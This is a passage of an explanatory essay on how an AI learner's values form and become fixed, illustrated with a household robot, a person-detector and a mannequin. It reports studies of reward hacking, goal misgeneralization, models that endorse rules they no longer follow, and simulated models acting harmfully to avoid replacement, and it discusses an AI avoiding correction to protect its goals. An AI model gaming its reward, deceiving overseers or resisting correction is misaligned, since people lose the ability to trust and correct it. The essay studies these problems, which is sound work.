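Deng, Huang and colleagues restricted what the model could learn from the reward. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples, which lacked the loophole, and recorded the main directions in which its weights changed. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that followed those directions. After two passes through the data, the true reward was between 0.510 and 0.529, depending on how many directions they kept, whereas ordinary training had reduced it to zero. The study is preliminary, and the method needs clean examples. Designers who had them could keep the detector longer.

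### Which concept does the learner acquire first?

Stopping early helps only if the learner goes through a good stage before a bad one, and Byrnes doubts that this always happens. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers a hypothetical brain-like AI with two learning processes. One builds a model of the world, and the other updates the system's desires (its value function) to match its reward. The closer the match, the more the system desires whatever the reward function mistakenly rewards, a problem Byrnes calls over-sculpting.

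Designers could limit it by pausing only the second process. The system would keep learning facts through the first, so it could still plan a way around a door that the family had started to lock.

Byrnes thinks that pausing updates can reduce gaming, but that a global stop after a set time is too crude. Early stopping works against ordinary overfitting because a network tends to learn the simple, real pattern in its data before the noise. But the goal designers intend may not be simpler than the one their reward supports. For example, a system that people train to be honest through rewards and corrections could learn either "don't be misleading" or "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, so the honest goal has no clear advantage in simplicity. Byrnes expects the system to learn the dishonest goal first, because people visibly react when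 they catch it misleading them, so an early stop would preserve the wrong goal.

For this reason, Byrnes prefers to block particular updates, as in the person-detector that learns only when people are present. Stopping updates is also risky because the remaining values may not fit new situations.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes how the intended concept could come first. Networks trained only to predict often represent a concept such as "tree" simply, for instance through the activity of one neuron. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps what is useful for predicting distant things and drops details such as the position of each molecule. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that human values would have a similarly simple representation. A learner built on such a network could score well by using its representation of human values as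 "a proxy for our proxy".

Stopping early can work only if the feedback is good enough to point to the right concept but too noisy to reveal exactly how its makers produced it. Wentworth warned that this window "may not even exist" and gave the whole approach only about a 10% chance of working. He and Byrnes therefore disagree mainly about whether the intended concept starts with an advantage, and less about whether early stopping is likely to succeed.

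The size of that head start determines how long the robot's window stays open. Suppose the evaluator weighs two explanations of the detector's labels. The first is that the detector fires at people and makes random mistakes 10% of the time. The second is that it also fires at every mannequin. Each time the detector labels a mannequin as a person, the odds shift tenfold toward the second explanation, because that label has a 10% chance under the first and a 100% chance under the second.

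If the evaluator starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the first explanation over the second, which is wrong, the two are equally likely after three separate encounters with mannequins. After four, the second is ahead by 10 to 1. With mannequins in 2% of scenes, the third encounter comes after about 150 scenes, so the detector should stop teaching the evaluator before then. If the odds start out even, a single mannequin puts the second explanation ahead. If random mistakes occurred 30% of the time, the window would last about six encounters, but the evaluator would also need more examples to learn about people.

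### Evidence on the order of learning

The curves in which true quality rises and then falls are weak evidence for Wentworth's view. In the geometric account, the learner follows the proxy from beginning to end, and the true reward rises at first only because the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions. Similarly, a robot that never distinguished people from mannequins would help people more often while it was learning to carry water.

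The weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues are more informative because they tested learned judgments directly. The strong students had already learned a great deal from pretraining, and their accuracy on reward modeling often rose before it fell, which is the order Wentworth hoped for.

Earlier training can also determine whether a learner takes up the wrong behavior at all. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained language models first to imitate example solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Removing every example of cheating from the first stage kept cheating near zero throughout the second, and the true reward reached about 0.78. The loophole was still there and the reward was not stopped early, so the change in the examples alone made the difference.

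This is another reason to train the robot's perception before the detector starts labeling. A network trained only on still photographs may learn "human shape" more easily than "person", in which case stopping the reward early would not help.

A concept can also be simple without being precise enough. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes points out that influence can change people's goals, which makes it hard to distinguish advice from manipulation. A robot that had correctly learned to help people, and not mannequins, might still talk someone into wanting a glass of water.

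### The next reward can be gamed too

In most of these experiments, stopping ends all training, so the policy no longer changes. The proposal ends only the detector's influence, and the robot keeps training on reward from the evaluator. Switching at the peak of the detector's usefulness prevents further gaming of the detector, but if the evaluator also makes mistakes, the robot can begin to exploit those.

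The evaluator's advantage is that it can keep changing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an analysis in which repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slowed overoptimization, although each round helped less than the one before. The family's corrections could similarly slow the robot's gaming of its evaluator if they include the situations the robot has learned to seek out. For example, if the robot spends its afternoons with a mannequin in the attic, the family has to find this out before they can correct it.

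## How do values fixed early behave in new situations?

If the designers fix the household robot's evaluator after the first month, it has to score everything the robot meets later using only what it had learned by then. The evaluator may have learned to respond to something that accompanied helping rather than to helping itself. The robot's perception may also change while the evaluator stays the same, or the robot may face a choice for which "helping" has no clear meaning.

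### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralization, a learner stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Unlike reward hacking, this can happen even if every reward was correct.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers later placed the coin at random, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

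An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident, so the failure may not show in the number of coins collected. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The first agent's small advantage may have come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value function, which resembles the robot's evaluator more closely than the policy does. They compared its output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although the value function gave its highest scores just before the wall. The policy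 had learned to go right and the value function to favor the wall, but neither had learned to seek the coin. Freezing this value function would have preserved its preference for the wall.

In another test, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether color or shape mattered. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this problem. If two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere, even when all the labels are correct.

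More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to seek it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. These results are another reason to include a few correctly labeled mannequins in the evaluator's early training.

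Tests in familiar surroundings cannot show whether training was varied enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used several methods to train simulated mice to find cheese in mazes. Mice trained with each method did well when the cheese was in the corner. When it was elsewhere, mice that failed to reach the cheese tended to be good at reaching the corner.

### The same failure in language models

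Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a language-model version of the coin test in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned math problems into four-option questions and trained models with reinforcement learning on a set where the correct answer was always A. The reward was always correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

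On new questions with the correct answers in random positions, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models could still do the math. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model often worked out the right answer in its written reasoning but then picked the wrong option. This happened on 19% of questions by a strict numerical check and on 66% as judged by another language model. Larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut of choosing A, but size alone did not predict which models would.

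The habit also affected answers to the one moral question the researchers tried. The most susceptible model chose a harmful option over honest work 84% of the time when the harmful option was A, and never when it was B.

Learned reward models can also pick up features that accompany good answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) examined the scores that several reward models gave to preferred answers on math problems, and found that the standard models' average scores varied considerably with answer length. A fixed reward model with such a bias would apply it to every later answer.

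In these examples, the learner settled on one simple feature. Training can also have stranger effects, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed with a model they deliberately built for this purpose in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught it two personas, each of which answered questions with one label and refused those with the other. Reinforcement learning on questions with the first label raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but lowered accuracy to zero on the same questions with the second label. The result shows that success in training can coexist with complete failure elsewhere, but not how often this happens in models that weren't designed to fail.

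### Path dependence

The feature a fixed evaluator ends up with depends on its history. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls this path dependence. If a system's desires keep updating until they match its reward, people can predict its goals by studying the reward. If the updates stop early, the goals depend on what the system experienced first, and perhaps even on the random numbers it started with. Byrnes considers this the lesser danger of stopping early, because people could still make some reasonable guesses about the goals.

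A capable system might also end the updates itself. Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't start to want them, and an AI that understood its own training could likewise avoid experiences that would change its goals, which would protect bad goals as well as good ones.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an agent's training history affects its later choices. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes. Most learned one goal and then another, and afterwards had to choose between pairs of objects, most of which had never been their goals. Their choices were fairly consistent, and early goals persisted. For example, an agent that learned to seek blue diamonds and then crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds.

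Brown and Young then tried to predict the choices of a larger set of 298 agents from their training. A model that used both stages in the right order correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. Accuracy fell only to 87.1% when the model ignored the order, but to 77.3% when it ignored everything before the last stage. The agents' choices therefore depended much more on what they had learned than on the order in which they had learned it.

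The order in which an agent learned two goals did matter when the goals shared a feature. An agent that first learned to seek red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, but valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. The robot could face the same problem, because mannequins and people share a shape.

In a simplified form of Brown and Young's model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the features present, in equal amounts, until the total is 1. A robot trained only on people, who have a human shape and answer when spoken to, assigns 0.5 to each feature, so a mannequin, which has only the shape, is worth 0.5. If an earlier stage rewards human shape alone until its value is 1, people are already worth 1, and later training on them adds nothing. The value of answering stays at 0, and a mannequin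 is worth as much as a person.

Early training can also determine what a language model learns from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

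The method also worked on a more serious problem, the harmful actions that models sometimes took in simulated office jobs to avoid being replaced. Early training on documents about the intended values, followed by example conversations, reduced the rate of these actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another.

These early values may not survive contrary examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about dispatchers who assign trading jobs according to a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit reduced this to 13%. But the model still endorsed the charter in conversation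 about as often as before, so asking it would not have revealed the change.

The charter also carried over weakly to new situations. Two of its seven rules appeared in the early documents but never in the later examples, even when all of those examples favored the charter. The model followed these two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports even weaker carryover. The effects of early training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

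In all these experiments, the network could still change during later training. Early values mattered most where the later examples did not determine which choice to make. If the robot's evaluator cannot change, the robot will also follow its early values where the evidence contradicts them.

### A fixed evaluator and a changing mind

An evaluator can also become wrong without changing. Byrnes suggested that goslings imprint on their mother when the brain trains a Thought Assessor to recognize "mommy" during a short window. In a comment on Byrnes's series about the safety of brain-like AI, a reader called azsantosk doubted that such a short window could capture everything useful about the mother, such as her sounds and smell. The reader added that loved ones change, as a baby does when it grows up. Above all, the rest of the brain keeps learning, so the signals that the assessor reads may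 gradually change their meaning.

Suppose the robot's evaluator reads the activity of its perception network as a vector, and has learned that one direction means "person". As the robot learns about other things, the direction that the network uses for people turns by 5 degrees a month. The evaluator still uses the old direction, so its score for a person is the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions. People look the same as before, but their score falls from 1 to 0.87 after six months, 0.5 after a year and 0 after a year and a half.

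As a remedy, the reader proposed that the assessor keep learning, for example by learning the mother's sounds whenever it recognized her by sight. The reader argued that this mattered even more for a rapidly learning AI, because its concepts of kindness and similar traits would need to keep up with its understanding of the world.

Byrnes replied that the drift was possible but might not be a problem in brains, since artificial networks are more prone to forgetting old things while learning new ones. If the drift was large, he was skeptical of a direct solution because no independent signal would remain to identify the mother. An assessor could learn from its own confident judgments, for instance by moving to complete certainty whenever it was more than 95% sure. Byrnes thought this might work, or the assessor might gradually start responding to patterns in noise. Alternatively, the mechanism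 might shut down when the goose reached adolescence and be replaced by a liking for very familiar geese. He stressed that all this was casual speculation.

The 95% rule would work for the robot if it met people often enough. Here the score stands for the evaluator's confidence. If the robot meets people monthly, the direction turns only 5 degrees between updates and the score stays above 0.99, so the evaluator keeps updating and follows the change. After four months without people, the angle is 20 degrees and the score is 0.94, so the evaluator no longer updates. If a mannequin scored 0.96, the same rule would raise its score to 1.

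The designers could prevent the drift by keeping a frozen copy of the early perception network for the evaluator to read. The evaluator then couldn't use anything the robot learned to perceive later. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suspected that freezing both the values and the representations they depend on might be the only general answer for extremely unfamiliar cases.

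### When the concept runs out

Even with stable perception, a concept can leave a new case undecided. Byrnes calls this the problem of concept extrapolation and regards it as the main danger of stopping updates early. A concept such as helpfulness combines associations that usually go together but can conflict in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes's example is whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. The household robot might face a smaller version when somebody on a diet asks it to hide the chocolate and later demands it back. If nothing like this happened in the first month, the evaluator still produces a score, but the score may depend on incidental details.

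A person in such a situation can imagine it from different angles and notice how each version feels, so innate social instincts keep providing new evidence. An AI without these instincts might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace its old concepts with new ones it does not care about. Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because terms like "human flourishing" partly mean "good". People use their whole moral sense to decide whether something counts as flourishing, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases.

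One commenter replied that language models can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from human writing and later training. The commenter thinks much of morality comes from culture, because instincts alone did not extend compassion very far. Before the 18th century, hardly anyone objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. The commenter would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morality of Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen human.

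Byrnes agreed that current language models are "basically fine" and credited this mainly to their imitation of human data. But he expected reinforcement learning to have a growing influence, and thought later systems might not imitate people at all. He also argued that science fiction does not test a model on truly unfamiliar cases, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. He conceded that he might have been thinking about the "flourishing" argument in the wrong way.

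In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction between being able to extend concepts as people do and being disposed to do so. He thinks advanced AIs will probably gain the ability, and he worries more about the disposition. The commenter's reply therefore applies best to an evaluator that can reason in words and gives weight to the result. A small network that only turns camera frames into scores cannot reason about a case, even if the robot's planner can.

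### How severe would the failures be?

The most pessimistic argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith reconstructs it in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the argument is that current methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behavior in training. The world such an AI would most want would be almost worthless by human standards, and a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world.

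Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough, but thinks people can aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. Such an AI can have imperfect values as long as it behaves safely in the dangerous situations it meets, much as an image classifier can be reliable enough in use without matching human judgment on every picture. Carlsmith still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to restrain AIs smarter than people.

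Byrnes reports a similar disagreement among other writers on AI risk. Some expect values fixed early to lead to deception and human extinction, while others expect philosophical mistakes or a future that is good but much worse than it could have been. He leans toward the first view, partly because he thinks many common moral intuitions rest on confused concepts, but he admits he has no precise argument for it.

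The experiments support the pessimists' claim that a learner with the wrong goal can remain skillful, and that a model can endorse the right goal in conversation while acting on another. But agents in mazes have no opportunity to seize power, so we can't tell from these results how far a capable system would go in pursuing the wrong goal. For the household robot, the harm from an error in the evaluator depends largely on what the evaluator scores. If it approves or rejects single actions, a mistake may mean only that somebody doesn't get a glass of water. But if the robot makes long plans to bring about whatever scores highest, a small error in the evaluator can affect everything the robot does.

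### Animals imprinted on the wrong species

Mis-imprinted animals also remain competent while pursuing the wrong thing. How long the mistaken preference lasts depends on the kind of imprinting. The chicks that became attached to a red box lost that preference soon after being exposed to a stuffed jungle fowl. Sexual imprinting, in which a young animal learns what a mate should look like, can last much longer.

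The biologist Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise male zebra finches. As adults, the males courted Bengalese finches when they had a choice. Many later paired with female zebra finches and raised young with them, yet still preferred Bengalese finches when Immelmann tested them again.

Wildlife biologists in Idaho ran into a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they placed eggs of the endangered whooping crane in the nests of sandhill cranes, hoping to start a new flock. The foster parents raised the young and led them on migration, but the whooping cranes did not form breeding pairs with one another. Biologists blamed imprinting on the wrong species, and the project ended.

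In 1998, Keith Kendrick and colleagues reported an experiment in which goats raised lambs and sheep raised kids. When the animals grew up, they preferred to socialize and mate with their foster mothers' species, and this preference was much stronger in males than in females. The researchers then kept them only with their own species. The females' preferences reversed within one to two years, but the males' had not changed after three.

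## Can values set early be corrected later?

In Kendrick's goats and sheep, the effects of early experience were reversible in some animals and apparently lasting in others. Closing the household robot's evaluator after the first month is a fairly small risk if its designers can reopen and correct it later. Otherwise, the first month may determine how the robot behaves for years.

### Drugs that reopen a window in mice

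Thyroid hormone can reopen the imprinting window in young chicks, and several psychedelic drugs reopen a window for social learning in adult mice. Adolescent mice readily learn to prefer bedding they shared with other mice over bedding where they were housed alone, but adults normally do not. In 2019, Romain Nardou and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported that MDMA restored this learning in adults and that cocaine did not.

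In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) tested four more drugs. Each adult mouse received one injection and took the bedding test two days later. Mice given psilocybin, LSD, ketamine or ibogaine preferred the bedding they associated with company, while mice given salt water had no clear preference. Each group had 9 to 18 mice. The critical period stayed open longer after drugs whose effects last longer in people.

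| Drug | Duration of effects in people | Window in mice |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 0.5–2 hours | Open at 2 days, closed at 1 week |
| Psilocybin | 3–6 hours | Open at 2 weeks, closed at 3 |
| MDMA | 3–6 hours | Open at 2 weeks, closed at 4 |
| LSD | 8–10 hours | Open at 3 weeks, closed at 4 |
| Ibogaine | 36–72 hours | Still open at 4 weeks |

The drugs did not make every kind of learning easier, such as how strongly mice learned to like cocaine. In slices of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, the connections between cells were about as strong as before, but the hormone oxytocin could now weaken them. Nardou and colleagues call this change in how easily connections can be altered metaplasticity. The closest equivalent in the robot would be to raise one network's learning rate η(t) without altering its weights.

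The evidence for the reopening is stronger than the evidence for its exact duration. When the researchers compared the mice with normal development, they accepted p-values up to 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05, and the ibogaine result at four weeks had a p-value of 0.076. In the data behind their curve of normal development, age explained only 11% of the variation between mice.

The animal's experience while the window is open also matters. According to the review *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment*, MDMA reopened the window in mice that received it in company, but not in isolated ones. The mice only had to learn a new preference, not give up an old one, so the experiments show that plasticity can return, but not that it would undo a mistaken attachment. If the robot's evaluator became plastic again while the robot was standing beside the mannequin, further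 learning might reinforce its mistake.

### When language models acquire their values

Researchers can follow how values form more closely in language models, because they can save copies during training and ask each copy the same questions. After pretraining on large amounts of text, a model usually learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. It then learns which answer in a pair is better in preference training.

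In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning largely set the models' stances, often very early in training. When a three-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps.

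The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, became more supportive instead. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Training moved the models toward the most common stance in each dataset, though developers mainly use this data to teach models to follow instructions.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on two common datasets then changed little, although one method raised support on questions about climate change by 0.27. They suggest, plausibly, that most changes were small because the better and worse answers in these datasets differ mainly in style.

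To test this, researchers wrote pairs of answers in which one supported a position and the other opposed it. A method that learns directly from such pairs raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. A form of reinforcement learning that penalizes drift from the fine-tuned model changed support by at most 0.02, though a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. The early values therefore lasted because later training either contained little contrary evidence or limited how far the model could change.

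An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. Versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the released models on tests of misaligned decisions, unsafe answers and cheating at programming tasks. The team warns that this may not apply to other models. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also reports that removing the fine-tuning examples that seem responsible for a bad trait often works surprisingly poorly.

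Later training can do more when it targets values. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

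In another run, the 5% contained only conversations about health, yet the model also cheated less at programming and deceived less in its written reasoning. The improvements were also fairly durable. After further training to give unsafe medical answers, a model trained on the beneficial traits deteriorated less than the ordinary model.

### Why corrections may not last

A correction can work at first and then fade when the model learns something else. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are elastic and tend to spring back toward what they learned from the most data. In their theory, a small amount of new training disturbs everything the model learned before, but not equally:

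size of earlier dataset × loss of fit to that dataset ≈ constant

The robot's evaluator might have learned from a million detector labels and a thousand family corrections. If the theory applied to it, later training on something else would damage its fit to the corrections a thousand times as much as its fit to the labels. The old mistake about mannequins could then return even if the detector gave no new labels.

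To test the theory, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed. Larger models and models with more pretraining declined faster at first.

This is good evidence that a thoroughly trained behavior can still be fragile. It is weaker evidence that models revert to their pretrained behavior, because the later examples directly taught the unwanted behavior.

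*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the reversion mainly to training examples that differ sharply from what the model would have predicted. Designers could protect the robot's good values by leaving out such examples. But if the robot is sure that a mannequin is a person, the family's correction will also differ sharply from its prediction, and the same filter would remove it.

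A small amount of contrary data can also change a model's values. Baines and colleagues taught a model a charter, and 164 examples favoring profit overrode it. Examples favoring the charter only partly reversed a preference for profit. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time when 2% of the later examples favored the charter.

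The mix of later examples mattered more than the amount of early text, even when that amount varied greatly. When trained with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, one model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose profit.

A family could easily correct a household robot that was this easy to change. But a guest could just as easily undo what the family had taught it by praising it a few dozen times, as a joke, for serving the mannequin.

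### Does starting earlier help?

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that developers should build values into the training data from the first text, because it may be too late for deep alignment by the time fine-tuning begins. Experiments on timing only partly support this argument.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was invented documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. This model chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. The effect lasted after both models went through identical fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time,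 and the other model 34%.

But the documents did not have to come early. After the same later training, the rate was 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% when about a tenth as many appeared only in the last 1%. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so the small difference could be due to chance.

Documents about misbehaving AI systems had a less lasting effect. A model trained on them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option 51% of the time at first, but after fine-tuning and preference training it did better than the model trained without extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later.

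The best starting time can also depend on how people use the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on only harmless text at first, then added safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. The safety data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers, examples of refusals, and tags marking harmful passages.

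When the models generated text in the usual way, those that started receiving the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest, and the one that never received it was the least safe. After further training on math problems, which can weaken safety, starting at about 20% worked best. When the system used the tags to discard continuations likely to turn harmful, starting at 0% worked best.

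The models that started earlier saw more safety data, but that alone doesn't explain why the best starting time varied. Starting early also made it easier to distinguish harmful from harmless passages using the network's internal activity. This is another reason to show the robot labeled mannequins early, because a later correction could then build on a distinction the robot could already perceive.

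### Evaluators that confirm their own judgments

An evaluator can stay wrong even while it can still learn. The writer Scott Alexander used the term "trapped prior" for a belief that persists because it shapes the experience that should test it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* applies the term to the fear of harmless spiders, in which a learned circuit predicts alarm and that prediction can itself set off the alarm.

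A simple formula shows why repeated experience may not help. Let V be the circuit's prediction, D the innate detector's signal, and c the share of the reaction that comes from the prediction itself. The reaction is then cV + (1 − c)D, and learning from it changes V by

α[cV + (1 − c)D − V] = α(1 − c)(D − V)

Suppose the prediction V starts at 1, the spider is harmless so D is 0, and the step size α is 0.1. If c is 0, V falls below 0.1 after 22 encounters. If c is 0.9, this takes 230 encounters. If c is 1, V never changes, however large α is.

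The handover can trap the robot's evaluator in the same way. If the evaluator learns to predict the total reward, its own score makes up a share 1 − w of that reward, where w is the detector's weight, so c equals 1 − w. As w falls to 0, the evaluator loses its only outside evidence, and reopening its plasticity at that point would not help.

Byrnes thinks correcting a trapped fear may take carefully designed exposure therapy, in which a person encounters the feared thing under controlled conditions. The robot's designers would need to give the evaluator the family's corrections as separate labels. If they mixed the corrections into a reward made up mostly of the evaluator's own score, the evaluator would learn from them only slowly.

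### Learners that avoid correction

A learner that understood its own training might deliberately avoid experiences that would change its goals, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that an AI with goals for the distant future would usually have a reason to keep them, because it would stop working toward them if they changed. Somebody who has worked for years to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is for a similar reason.

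Byrnes considers this a strong default, though not inevitable. People often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older, and an AI might have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek correction.

Correction is therefore safer before a learner can predict how training will change it. Tice and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model that starts fine-tuning with values close to the intended ones may be less likely to acquire a bad goal and then protect it.

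At a minimum, the household robot's designers should not let the robot decide which corrections it receives. If it avoids the attic, where a second mannequin stands, they can train the evaluator on scenes recorded there. This would be enough for a robot that avoids places out of habit, but perhaps not for a system that deliberately protects its goals.

### Alternatives to closing the window

The designers have options between keeping the detector at full weight and removing it forever. They could give it a small permanent weight, use it only for regular checks, or reopen the evaluator to changes when something seems wrong.

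If the detector's reward keeps a permanent weight, engineers don't need to know exactly when the sensitive period ends. Harwani and Zheng reasoned the same way when they mixed examples of later material into all of training instead of only its early phase. Their experiments concerned training data, not rewards, so they do not show how large a detector's weight should be. Plantinga and colleagues suggest testing how little continued exposure would preserve the traces of a forgotten language, and engineers could similarly look for the smallest useful reward.

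The drawback is that the robot can still game the detector. Suppose again that it can make six trips to the mannequin in the time one trip to the person in the garden takes. The detector scores every delivery 0.9, while the evaluator gives 0.9 for the person and 0.1 for the mannequin. Serving the mannequin then pays better when

6 × (0.1 + 0.8w) > 0.9

which is true for any w above 0.0625. A permanent weight of 5% would be safe, but 10% would not. If the robot became faster and could make seven trips, the limit would fall to about 3.6%, and the 5% would no longer be safe either.

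Periodic audits avoid this problem because the detector gives no reward. Once a month, for example, the designers could run it on recorded scenes and compare its results with the evaluator's. The detector is crude, but its weights never change, so it cannot drift with the evaluator. In the earlier example with 1,000 scenes, a perfect evaluator's results would differ from the detector's on 118. If that number later rose to 200, either the evaluator or the home would have changed, and the family could label the scenes where the results differ to find out which.

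Audits take people's time, and an error can last a month before anyone notices. Like the agreement rule, audits miss mistakes that the detector and the evaluator share, so the designers should add some scenes with known answers.

They should also test what the robot does, since Baines and colleagues' model still endorsed a charter that it had come to follow only rarely. The model followed the charter even less often when doing so became more expensive. Similarly, a robot might pass a test when the person is beside the kitchen but fail when the person is two floors up.

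The third option is to keep the evaluator closed until there are signs of error. Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries a week and the evaluator reopens after three or more complaints in a week. If people normally complain about 1% of deliveries, it would reopen by chance in about 8% of weeks, or about four times a year. If the complaint rate rose to 5%, it would reopen in about 88% of weeks. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. The complaints also have to come from people, because an evaluator with a trapped prior would not detect its own errors.

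Each time the designers reopen the evaluator for correction, they also risk making it worse. Training it on mannequins could make it less accurate about people in wheelchairs, and a few false labels could do lasting harm. The designers could limit this risk by saving a copy first, mixing old examples with the new corrections, and restoring the copy if the evaluator did worse on known scenes. Closing the evaluator permanently takes less work and prevents this damage, but it also preserves every mistake the evaluator already makes.

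Audits and reopening can be combined by using audit results to choose when to reopen the evaluator, then correcting it with the family's labels. The detector then helps people find mistakes, but its own errors aren't passed on to the evaluator because the corrections come from the family.
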